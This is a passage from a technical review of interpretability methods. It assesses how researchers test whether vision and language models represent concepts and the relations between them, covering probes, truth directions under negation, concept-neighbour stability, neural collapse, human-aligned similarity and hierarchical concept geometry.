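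Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues review models that avoid this by taking their concepts from a knowledge base, a list of 20,000 common English words or GPT-3, and using CLIP to measure how well a picture fits each word. But "flippers" then means whatever CLIP associates with the word.

A single value per concept can also be too little information to predict the label well. Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, give each concept a vector. The network computes one vector for the concept's presence, **c**ⱼ⁺, and another for its absence, **c**ⱼ⁻, estimates the probability *p*ⱼ that the concept is present, and mixes them:

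**c**ⱼ = *p*ⱼ**c**ⱼ⁺ + (1 − *p*ⱼ)**c**ⱼ⁻

The label predictor receives all the mixed vectors together. A researcher can still switch a concept on or off by setting *p*ⱼ to 1 or 0. However, a vector can also hold information other than the concept it is named after, which is a form of concept leakage covered in a later section.

### What the examples leave open

All of these methods rely at some point on a person connecting a set of examples with a word. Räz argues that this makes them unreliable, for the same reason that labelled pictures do not determine what the label means.

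Network dissection can only return a concept that someone has outlined in the pictures. If the network uses some other concept, the method will return the best match from a list that doesn't contain it. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which holds that the best available hypothesis may still be false, because the true one may not be among those available. Longer lists help somewhat. Lee and colleagues describe a method that compares a filter's most activating pictures with 20,000 common words, and another that allows combinations such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The combinations achieve a higher IoU than single concepts, but adding candidates to a list can't make its best match worse, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the network uses the combination.

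A person inspecting the regions isn't limited to the fixed list, but the ambiguity remains. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, points out that a region containing a plane also fits the description "a tube with wings". In the published version, Räz suggests that the network may be responding to a "shiny tube with horizontal bars". He connects this with Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the problem that pointing at something does not settle which of several descriptions one means.

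The difference matters for testing links because "aeroplane" implies "vehicle" and "made by people", while "tube with wings" implies neither. If a researcher finds a direction that separates aeroplanes from other things but no connection from it to "vehicle", the network may have the concept without the link, or the direction may never have stood for "aeroplane". Unusual cases could help to decide between these explanations, such as a dragonfly, which is roughly a tube with wings but not an aeroplane, or a flying-wing aircraft, which is an aeroplane without much of a tube.

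CAVs give researchers more control, because they can use as many and as varied examples as they like. But the examples can still fail to separate one concept from another. Freiesleben describes a set in which the basketballs are the only orange objects, so the vector for "basketball" could equally represent "orange". Bottleneck models can have the same problem. A unit trained to detect wing colour may respond to the colour of the whole bird if the two usually match.

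One of the two remedies Räz proposes is to apply several methods and trust a concept more if they agree. This works best when the methods have different weaknesses. Feature visualisation, for instance, uses an optimisation procedure to construct an artificial picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. That procedure can go wrong, but fitting a CAV does not depend on it, so agreement between the two methods is some evidence for the concept. The evidence is never conclusive, and Räz notes that it is only as good as the methods combined. The methods could also share a fault, for example if the person who reads "aeroplane" into the artificial picture also chose the aeroplane photographs for the CAV. Feature visualisation can also produce very different pictures for the same unit. In an example Freiesleben gives, three runs with slightly different settings produced pictures resembling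 cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

The other remedy is synthetic data, in which the researcher labels the body parts and textures as well as the animals. One could then train a network on these pictures and check whether a method finds the labeled parts. Synthetic pictures can also separate features that merely happen to occur together, for example by showing blue basketballs. Räz thinks the main challenge is finding a principled way to label the intermediate concepts. Someone has to decide whether "wing" or "horizontal bar" goes on the list, so the problem of the bad lot returns at an earlier stage. It is also unclear how well a method that succeeds on simple artificial pictures would work on a network trained on photographs.

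### Why a probe can find what the network does not use

A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use, as the last step of a bird classifier shows. If a probe finds "visible wings" along a direction **v**, moving the activation along **v** by ε changes the score for label *k* by ε(**w**ₖ·**v**), where **w**ₖ is the label's weight vector. If **v** is perpendicular to every **w**ₖ, no score changes. The probe could then detect wings correctly every time, even though what it reads has no effect on the labels at that step. This can easily happen because activations retain a lot of information from the picture, and nothing forces later layers to use all of it.

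Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give an example of accurate information that can be extracted from someone who doesn't believe it. An investor's uncle is always wrong about share prices, so the investor can forecast them accurately by reversing his advice. The reversed forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts. They take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is mainly evidence for the first condition.

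The accuracy may even overstate how much the network has learned, because a flexible probe can learn the task itself from its training labels. Control tasks check for this by training a probe on an arbitrary task of the same form. For a probe that detects hooked beaks, a researcher could toss a coin for each species and train a second probe to predict the results. Each species keeps its result throughout, so the second probe can succeed by recognising species and memorising which ones came up heads. If the probes get 95% right on beaks and 90% on coins, most of the success on beaks could come from the same kind of memorising. The difference between the two accuracies, here 5 points, is called selectivity. Testing the beak probe on species absent from its training data is another way to check for memorising.

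A probe can also be tested on an untrained network. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted four kinds of probe to the language model Llama-3.1-8B to separate true from false statements about animals. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. All four probes reached 1.0 on the trained model, but scored between 0.50 and 0.58 when the researchers replaced its weights with random numbers. The separation therefore depended on something the model had learned. The comparison would be less clear for a property such as blue feathers, because colour is already present in an image's pixels and could still be detectable after random layers.

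Both controls test only whether the probe's success depends on what the network learned, so neither can show that the network uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to intervene on the activations or compare the probe's predictions with the network's behaviour.

### "True" without "not"

In work on truth probes, for example, researchers seem to have found a category, but it lacks a basic logical link. If "Paris is in France" is true, "Paris is not in France" is false, so a direction that represents truth should give a statement and its negation opposite labels.

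Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer language model from 2023. Following a method by Azaria and Mitchell, they trained probes on plain statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested them on scientific facts and on negated versions of those facts. They then trained new probes on all the plain statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. About half the statements were true in each case.

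| Layer | Plain facts (% correct) | Negated facts (% correct) | Negated facts after wider training (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

The first probes did worse than guessing on negations, so they must have tracked something that correlates with truth in plain statements but tends to correlate with falsehood in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that would fit the original training data as well as truth does, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". The labelled statements did not determine which property the probe would learn, which is the same problem Räz describes.

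Building the link into the training does not solve the problem either. In contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, the probe sees pairs of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻ without being told which is true. Training minimises

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²,

where *p* is the probe's output. The first term rewards probabilities that sum to 1 and the second discourages the answer 0.5 for everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, the probes achieved low losses but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer they gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so they had mostly learned to detect the negation. That solution satisfies both terms perfectly and has nothing to do with truth. The researchers had normalised the activations to prevent it, without success.

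#### Two directions instead of one

*Truth is Universal* (2024) explains the failure by distinguishing two directions. One points from false to true for all statements. The other points from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones. Call them **g** (for general) and **q**. A simplified version of the idea is

**a** ≈ **m** + *t***g** + *ts***q**,

where **m** is an average activation, *t* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *s* is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. On plain statements alone, the difference between the average true and the average false activation points along **g** + **q**, so suppose that the probe uses this direction. On negated statements, its average score for true statements exceeds its average for false ones by

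2(**g** − **q**)·(**g** + **q**) = 2(‖**g**‖² − ‖**q**‖²).

The probe therefore works on negations if **g** is longer than **q**, and reverses the labels if **q** is longer. Training on both kinds of statement helps because **q** then no longer predicts the label. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had found that training data containing the word "not" improved results on other negated statements.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced the two directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer they subtracted the average activation and fitted a linear probe to plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning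 they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers they began to work on negations too. The variance related to truth also shifted from **q** to **g**. At layer 7, **q** accounted for about 38% of it and **g** for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and **g** dominated in later layers.

A probe that only detected the word "not" would have scored about 0.5 on the negated statements, because they all contain it. A score near 0 is expected from a probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together. The direction that looked like "true" in the early layers may therefore have reflected something closer to an association between two names. The model combines this association with "not" only in later layers, and a test using only plain statements would not have revealed the difference.

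#### Newer models and the remaining failures

Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the statements' negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard. They also used only one layer per model. For the smaller models this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions to be about equal. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from the choice of layer. The choice of layer cannot be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last layers of LLaMA 30b, where they should have worked according to the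 later pattern. The older models probably did represent negation less well.

The newer directions still don't capture everything that "true" covers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for plain statements also worked on two facts joined by "and", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. They also tried placing "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the best direction with this prompt was almost perpendicular to the best direction without it, so a researcher who found "true" in one setting could be using the wrong direction in the other. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

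Laubrock's results show why researchers still need to check whether a model uses what a probe finds. He compared probes with the models' own answers in six open-weight language models, before and after the post-training that turns such models into assistants. Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Before post-training, several of the models still answered poorly, even though the probes read the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Post-training largely corrected the answers. When Laubrock swapped activations between the two versions of a model, the improvement transferred with activations from the middle layers at the positions after the statement. A probe alone would not have revealed that, before post-training, these models failed to link the truth of a negated statement to their answers.

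## Measuring which concepts lie close together inside the network

Once a researcher has a vector for each concept, such as a CAV or the average activation for pictures of one species, they can measure which vectors lie near each other. If "hummingbird" is nearer to "ostrich" than to "bee", the network seems to group the two birds by something other than their looks. Distance between vectors can be measured in several ways, which can give different results for the same vectors.

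### Distances, matrices and lists of neighbours

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way. It ignores the vectors' lengths but depends on the choice of origin. Suppose a network represents "sparrow" as (10, 1) and "ostrich" as (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, so they look almost identical. But if the average over all the network's categories is (10, 0), the first number doesn't distinguish either bird from the average category. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Researchers often subtract the average for this reason. If a paper reports high similarities without doing so, they may only reflect what all the network's categories have in common.

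Representational similarity analysis compares the similarities between concepts in the network with those in a second source, such as people's ratings. The researcher computes the similarity of every pair of concepts in each source, then correlates the two sets of numbers, usually by rank order alone. Suppose three pairs rank, from most to least similar, as sparrow–bat, sparrow–ostrich, ostrich–bat in the network and as sparrow–ostrich, sparrow–bat, ostrich–bat in people's ratings. Two pairs differ by one rank each, so Spearman's formula gives a correlation of 1 − 6(1 + 1)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The two sources don't have to represent concepts in the same space, so this method can compare a network with people, or two networks whose layers differ in size.

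Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at the concepts closest to each one. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, define the distance between two sets of concept vectors *B* and *B*′ as

δ(*B*, *B*′) = 1 − (1/*k*) Σᵢ |*N*(**v**ᵢ) ∩ *N*(**v**′ᵢ)| / *t*,

where *k* is the number of concepts and *N*(**v**ᵢ) is the list of the *t* concepts nearest to concept *i*. Take *t* = 3 and, to keep the arithmetic short, average over only two concepts. In the first set, the neighbours of "white wings" are "white tail", "white back" and "white belly". In the second, "black bill" has replaced "white belly", so the overlap is 2/3. If the lists for "black bill" have one concept in common, that overlap is 1/3. The average is 0.5, so the distance is 0.5.

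### Whether concept vectors keep the same neighbours

Raman and colleagues used this distance to test whether popular methods capture the relationships between concepts. They set four criteria:

- Stability: the neighbours should stay the same when the researcher repeats the training from a different random start.
- Robustness: they should stay the same when the data change slightly. The researchers flipped 1% of the concept labels and added noise to the pictures.
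- Responsiveness: they should change when the data change completely, to random pixels and coin-toss labels.
- Faithfulness: they should reflect known relationships in the data. In practice, concepts that change the predicted labels in similar ways should be neighbours, as when "white body" and "white head" both make "pigeon" more likely.

The study compared CAVs with the vectors from concept embedding models, averaged over the training pictures that show the concept. It also included Concept2Vec, which learns vectors from how often concepts occur together, and "label vectors", which list whether the concept is present in each picture. The researchers treated the label vectors as the ground truth.

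The simplest of their four datasets was Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which every digit has its own colour. The nearest neighbour of "digit 2" should therefore be the colour of the 2s. CAVs, Concept2Vec and label vectors got this right for every concept, and concept embeddings did so for 87%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. When the researchers added the slight noise, however, the robustness score of CAVs fell to 0.12, meaning that only about one concept in eight kept its nearest neighbour.

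The other datasets were dSprites (simple drawn shapes), CheXpert (chest X-rays with 13 medical annotations) and CUB (bird photographs with 112 attributes such as wing colour). The results for birds were the worst:

| Vectors for bird attributes | Stability | Robustness | Responsiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
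| Concept2Vec | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Label vectors | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Two random lists of 3 neighbours out of 111 would overlap by 3/111 on average, or about 0.03, so the CAVs and concept embeddings are no more stable than random lists. Their high responsiveness isn't evidence that they work well either, since random lists would score about 0.97. On the X-rays, chance is 3/12, or 0.25, and the CAVs scored 0.26 for stability and 0.21 for robustness. Concept embeddings did better, at 0.44 and 0.50.

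Near-ties within small groups of attributes can't explain an overlap score of 0.01. Many bird attributes are related, so a tiny change could reorder the top three neighbours without altering the overall structure. But if the three neighbours were drawn at random from a group of ten closely related attributes, the overlap would still be about 0.3.

The instability matters in concept bottleneck models, where an expert can correct some of the concepts before the network predicts a label. Raman and colleagues filled in the remaining concepts from their nearest corrected neighbours. With label vectors, this improved accuracy on the birds when the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concept groups, but with CAVs or concept embeddings it reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

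These results are better evidence about the methods than about the networks. Raman and colleagues fitted each CAV by comparing a concept with three randomly selected reference concepts, and a CAV depends heavily on its counterexamples. The network may have had a stable arrangement of concepts that the CAVs failed to recover. It is therefore worth repeating the whole procedure from several random starts before interpreting a list of neighbours.

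The choice of ground truth is a bigger problem for testing understanding, because the label vectors record only which concepts occur together. In Coloured MNIST, the link between a digit and its colour is a shortcut that the dataset's designers built in, and nothing about being a 2 implies any colour. A network that represented digit and colour separately would score badly on this test but would arguably represent digits better. Bird attributes are a mixed case, because a white head and a white body often occur together in nature, but neither implies the other.

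#### Later results from language models

Language models may have more consistent neighbourhoods. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took the activation at a word's own position in prompts such as "Thinking of the following concept: *w*", rather than fitting a vector from labelled examples. They compared models by centred kernel alignment, which takes two matrices of pairwise similarities and returns 1 if they are the same up to rotation and scale. They shuffled the data 200 times to find how much alignment would arise by chance, and counted only the alignment above that level.

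Hu and colleagues report that the relations between concepts were shared across models and that co-occurrence statistics could not account for the sharing. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with Raman and colleagues' results. Centred kernel alignment gives most weight to the large differences between concepts, so two models could score as very similar and still differ in each word's three nearest neighbours. The models were also probably trained on much of the same text, which could give them the same mistaken associations.

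The individual vectors were much less stable than the relations between them. When the prompt asked about a typical situation involving the word, or about its sensory properties, each word's activation moved in its own direction. The most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Words with many close neighbours moved less, though the correlation was modest (−0.22 to −0.32). A distance measured in one prompt may therefore not hold in another.

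A researcher can also find an SAE feature's neighbours, either by computing the cosine similarity between its direction and those of other features, or by counting how often it is active on the same input as each of them. The two measures can disagree. Features for "sparrow" and "ostrich" might have similar directions but rarely be active together, while "hummingbird" and "feeder" could often be active together despite having dissimilar directions. Neighbour lists from SAEs of different sizes are also hard to compare, because larger SAEs have more specific features. The neighbours of "hummingbird" in a large SAE may all be other birds, while those of "bird" in a small one could be "insect" or "branch".

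### Cats, dogs and cars

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested whether networks keep concepts distinct while placing related ones closer together. They started with two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. For each of three concepts (cats, dogs and cars), they averaged the activations in the layer just before the final classifier over 100 pictures, then divided by the total so that the values summed to 1. They call the result an activation blueprint, and it gives each unit's typical share of the layer's activity.

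To compare a picture with a blueprint, they turned the picture's activation into shares *P* in the same way and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the blueprint *Q*:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σₖ *P*(*k*) log [*P*(*k*) / *Q*(*k*)]

Ponde and colleagues added a tiny constant to *Q* to avoid dividing by zero. With only two units, a picture with shares (0.5, 0.5) has a divergence of 0.02 from a blueprint of (0.6, 0.4) and 0.22 from one of (0.8, 0.2). The measure isn't symmetric, so they averaged the two directions to get distances between concepts.

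Pictures were closest to their own blueprint, and in both networks cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. Euclidean and cosine distances gave the same order. ImageNet labels individual breeds rather than "dog", so the network had formed a coherent group without being given a label for it.

Pictures of concepts that ImageNet does not include were less coherent. Microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, diverged much more from their own blueprints. The classifiers also gave them many different labels, and the five most common covered only 37% to 63% of the pictures, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars.

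The design cannot show that the networks grouped cats with dogs because both are animals. Cats and dogs also look alike, with fur, four legs and two forward-facing eyes, and people photograph them in similar places. The choice of pictures may also have made the two seem closer, since the listed sources include a single collection for cats and dogs and a separate one for cars. Three concepts give only three distances to rank, so a random ordering would put cats and dogs closest one time in three. Agreement between the two networks adds little evidence, because both learned from ImageNet.

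A better test would use pairs like those described earlier, where similarity in appearance doesn't match similarity in meaning. Dolphins, for example, resemble sharks but are more closely related to cats. Running the same comparison on an untrained network would also help show how much of the ordering is already present in the pixels.

#### Separating kinds of text

Ponde and colleagues then compared texts using the language models GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. They averaged each sentence's activations in the last layer and divided the typical distance between sentences of different classes by the typical distance between sentences of the same class. This separability ratio is 1 when the classes are not separated.

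| Pair of classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

They take this to show that separation weakens as the concepts become harder for people to tell apart. The middle row only partly supports that, because the ratio fell slightly for GPT-OSS-20B but rose slightly for BERT-large. With 100 sentences per class, neither change is large enough to mean much.

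The drop to 1.012 is much larger, but these texts differ in more than subject. The computer science examples are textbook definitions and the Shakespeare examples are lines such as "Brevity is the soul of wit," so they also differ in period, style and vocabulary. The two technical fields share a style and technical vocabulary, but their sentences come from more than one source. The hate speech and the other tweets all come from one collection about the 2020 US election. Ponde and colleagues chose a single source so that differences in style or platform would not affect the result. This is sensible for that pair but makes it hard to compare with the others.

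One control would be to measure the same ratio for a clear distinction within the same tweets, such as whether the writer supports Biden or Trump. If that ratio were also near 1.01, the low figure would reflect the tweets' shared source and not the ambiguity of hate speech. The labels may also be partly responsible for the low ratio. One tweet labelled as hate speech reads "Worship of dictator trump", which many people would not call hateful.

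A model may represent the difference between two classes even if the true ratio is only 1.01, because the distance is calculated over every dimension and the difference can lie along just one. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers in each activation. Suppose, as a simplification, that each varies independently with a variance of 1, and that the averages of the two classes are 10 apart along one direction. A probe with its boundary halfway between the averages would misclassify fewer than one sentence in a million. But the mean squared distance is 2 × 2,880 = 5,760 within a class and 5,760 + 100 = 5,860 between classes, so the ratio of the distances is √(5,860/5,760), or about 1.01.

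Besides comparing averages, Ponde and colleagues tested whether the two classes differ in how their activations vary. For hate speech, the difference was marginal in GPT-OSS-20B (*p* = 0.025) and not significant in BERT-large (*p* = 0.13). Adding an instruction to classify the text did not increase it. However, they tested only the last layer, and the work on truth directions showed that a distinction can look quite different from one layer to the next. They conclude only that a lack of separation does not make classification impossible but is a reason to investigate further.

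### Training that pushes all classes equally far apart

Distances in the last layer also depend on how long the network has trained. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers of three designs on seven datasets, and kept training them after they had practically stopped making errors on their training pictures. They found a pattern they call neural collapse, in which the activations of all training pictures in a class shrink towards the class average. The class averages move towards being equally far from one another, and the label weights come to point in the same directions as the averages. Eventually the classifier picks the class whose average is nearest.

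The angle between the averages follows from the symmetry. Subtract the overall average from each of the *C* class averages, so that they sum to zero (with equally large classes), and scale them to length 1. If every pair has the same cosine similarity *c*, the squared length of the sum is

*C* + *C*(*C* − 1)*c* = 0, so *c* = −1/(*C* − 1).

*c* is −0.11 with ten classes and about −0.001 with ImageNet's thousand. In a fully collapsed network, "hummingbird" would therefore be exactly as far from "ostrich" as from "truck", regardless of what the network had represented earlier. The training objective encourages this because it treats every wrong label as equally wrong.

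Some similarity by meaning seems to appear before collapse. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) compared networks' similarity matrices with one based on meaning and one based on full collapse. The match with meaning rose early in training and then declined, while the match with collapse increased later, especially in larger models. A researcher could therefore find a link between related categories halfway through training but not at the end, even though the network's accuracy was no worse.

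It is less clear how far this goes in ordinary networks. On ImageNet, *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found only moderate collapse. The class averages still grouped by superordinate category in the last round of training, though this structure was gradually fading, and the paper predicts that a larger network trained for longer would collapse fully. Language models can move towards the symmetrical arrangement, but *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) points out that they cannot reach it. In a space of *d* dimensions, at most *d* + 1 points can be equally far from each other (three in a plane, for example), and a language model has to choose between many more words than that.

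Collapse can also hide structure without removing it. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs, such as birds with horses and cats with ships. A ResNet-18 trained on the five merged labels collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers split each cluster in two automatically and trained a linear probe with the resulting groups as labels. The probe reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 rounds of training.

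This is strong evidence that the network had kept birds and horses apart when its labels did not require it to. However, the result only concerns differences within a label. It does not show whether birds remain closer to horses than to trucks when all three have separate labels. The best evidence on that question is the fading structure in *Hypernym Bias*. The surviving clusters must also come from the pictures themselves, since the labels did not distinguish birds from horses, so they could reflect only what the animals look like.

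A large distance between two concepts in the last layer is weak evidence that the network doesn't link them, because earlier layers may retain the link. A researcher should therefore measure several layers and, where possible, several stages of training.

### Matching human judgements of similarity

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) makes the most thorough comparison with people. It uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The network's answer is the picture left out of the pair whose activations have the highest dot product. Random guessing would match the person's choice 33% of the time.

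The researchers collected a new dataset, Levels, from 473 people using triplets of pictures. Some triplets had pictures from three quite different categories, some had three pictures from a single category, and others had two pictures from one category and one from another. The researchers then tested vision networks before and after training them to agree with human judgements.

| Type of triplet | Agreement before (%) | Agreement after (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
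|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| One category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

(Some networks exceed the human figure because it measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, and individuals vary.)

The first column is the most relevant here. Networks trained to classify ImageNet were very good at telling categories apart. But when comparing three different categories, the basic ImageNet classifier, ViT-B, agreed with people only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. DINOv2, which learns from pictures without any labels, did best, at 57%. This would be expected if training on labels pushes classes towards equal distances from each other, although DINOv2 also had more pictures to learn from.

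An ordinary classifier may group cats with dogs rather than with cars, but Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks grouped pairs such as dogs and fish, which are both animals but look different, much less systematically. ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

#### How the alignment works

Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a small set of them to generate a much larger one. They began with 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about 1,854 objects, which 12,340 people had given for an existing dataset called THINGS. They took SigLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, and learned a single linear transformation of its activations,

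**x**′ = **W****x** + **b**,

to bring its answers closer to people's. This raised its agreement from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the estimated ceiling was 66.7%. The transformed network then served as a teacher.

The researchers used the teacher's activations to sort ImageNet into 500 clusters. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher assigned to each possible pair. The probability that pictures *a* and *b* are the pair is exp(*S*ₐᵦ) divided by the sum of exp(*S*) over all three pairs, where *S*ₐᵦ is the dot product for *a* and *b*. With scores of 2 for sparrow and ostrich, 1 for sparrow and bat and 0 for ostrich and bat, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The other networks, the students, were trained to reproduce these probabilities and not just the most likely answer, so they also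 learned how uncertain people tend to be. A penalty kept their weights near the original values.

After this training, pictures from the same superordinate category tended to move closer together and pictures from different ones moved apart. Lizards, for example, moved towards other animals. The students' uncertainty also became more strongly correlated with how long people took to answer. On triplets of three different categories, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

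The rearrangement also improved results on tasks other than odd-one-out. When a classifier had only one labelled picture per class to learn from, its accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also rose on benchmarks where the test pictures come from different subgroups than the training pictures, and by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong. The rearrangement therefore affected how well a classifier could extend a label to unfamiliar examples, which a change in distances would not necessarily do.

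This may not mean that the networks acquired human concepts. The researchers told participants they could judge by meaning or by appearance, so the networks' agreement with them can come from either. The teacher had also learned from captions, in which lizards and dogs may both be called animals, and may have passed on associations between words. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that human judgements contain contradictions and vary between individuals and cultures, and that their method ignores context.

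They also tested two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did as well as or slightly better than the stronger vision networks, but clearly worse than the aligned ones. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### Why closeness is not an inference

Even if a network placed every bird near every other bird, stably and in agreement with people, this would not show what it can infer. "Penguin" may be equally close to "bird" and to "puffin", but being a penguin implies being a bird and rules out being a puffin. A single number for closeness cannot distinguish these two relations. Concepts linked by inference can also lie far apart. In the bird data, "white body" and "black body" seldom occur together, so their label vectors are distant, yet the presence of one is good evidence that the other is absent.

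A distance, like a probe, can reflect parts of the activation that the network does not use. Suppose "hummingbird" and "ostrich" differ by 1 along the directions that later layers use and by 10 along an unused direction. The total distance is √(1² + 10²), or about 10. If "hummingbird" and "truck" differ by 3 along the used directions and by 0 along the unused one, a distance measure will place the hummingbird nearer to the truck, even though it is nearer to the ostrich along the directions that later layers use.

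## Testing whether specific categories are nested under general ones

Every dog is an animal, but most animals are not dogs, so a test for nesting needs a measure that treats the two concepts differently. Cosine similarity does not, because it is symmetric. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that does for language models. They argue that the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "animal".

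Suppose a model has only three dimensions and represents "animal" as (2, 0, 0) and "dog" as (2, 1, 0). The difference is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with "animal" is 0, so "dog" is the whole "animal" vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. If "dog" were (1, 1, 0) instead, the difference would be (−1, 1, 0) and the dot product −2, so "dog" would fail the test.

The order of the concepts matters. If we swap them, we compare "dog" with "animal" minus "dog". The dot product is (2, 1, 0)·(0, −1, 0) = −1, so "animal" is not nested under "dog". If "cat" is (2, 0, 1), its cosine similarity to "dog" is 0.8 because both contain the "animal" part. The difference between "dog" and "cat" is perpendicular to "animal".

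### Why nesting should appear as a right angle

The argument starts from the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a vector **λ** and has a vector **γ**(*y*) for each word *y* that could come next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can also be parts of words.) The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(**λ**·**γ**(*y*)). Adding a vector **v** to **λ** therefore changes the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two words by

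**v**·(**γ**(*y*₁) − **γ**(*y*₀)).

If **v** represents "animal" and nothing else, adding it should make "dog" more likely relative to "truck" but not relative to "cat". Its dot product with each animal word's vector must then be the same. The difference between the "dog" and "animal" vectors represents what separates dogs from other animals. Adding **v** should not change that contrast, so the difference must be perpendicular to **v**.

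Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. One can stretch all the word vectors along some axis and shrink **λ** to compensate, which leaves every probability as it was but changes the angles. Park and colleagues settle this by whitening the word vectors:

**g**(*y*) = Cov(**γ**)^(−1/2) (**γ**(*y*) − E[**γ**]),

where the average E[**γ**] and the covariance Cov(**γ**) are taken over the whole vocabulary. The whitened vectors vary equally in every direction. The ordinary dot product between them is what the researchers call the causal inner product. They chose it because it should make concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. The choice affects the result, because the right angles disappeared when they left out the whitening.

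### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested the idea mainly on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, which gave 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They estimated a vector for each category using a form of linear discriminant analysis, which is designed to find a direction along which the category's words have nearly the same value and are well separated from other words.

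The researchers fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and scaled the scores so that a member should get 1 and any other word 0. The vectors worked on the remaining words, which scored close to 1 on average, while random words scored close to 0. The cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

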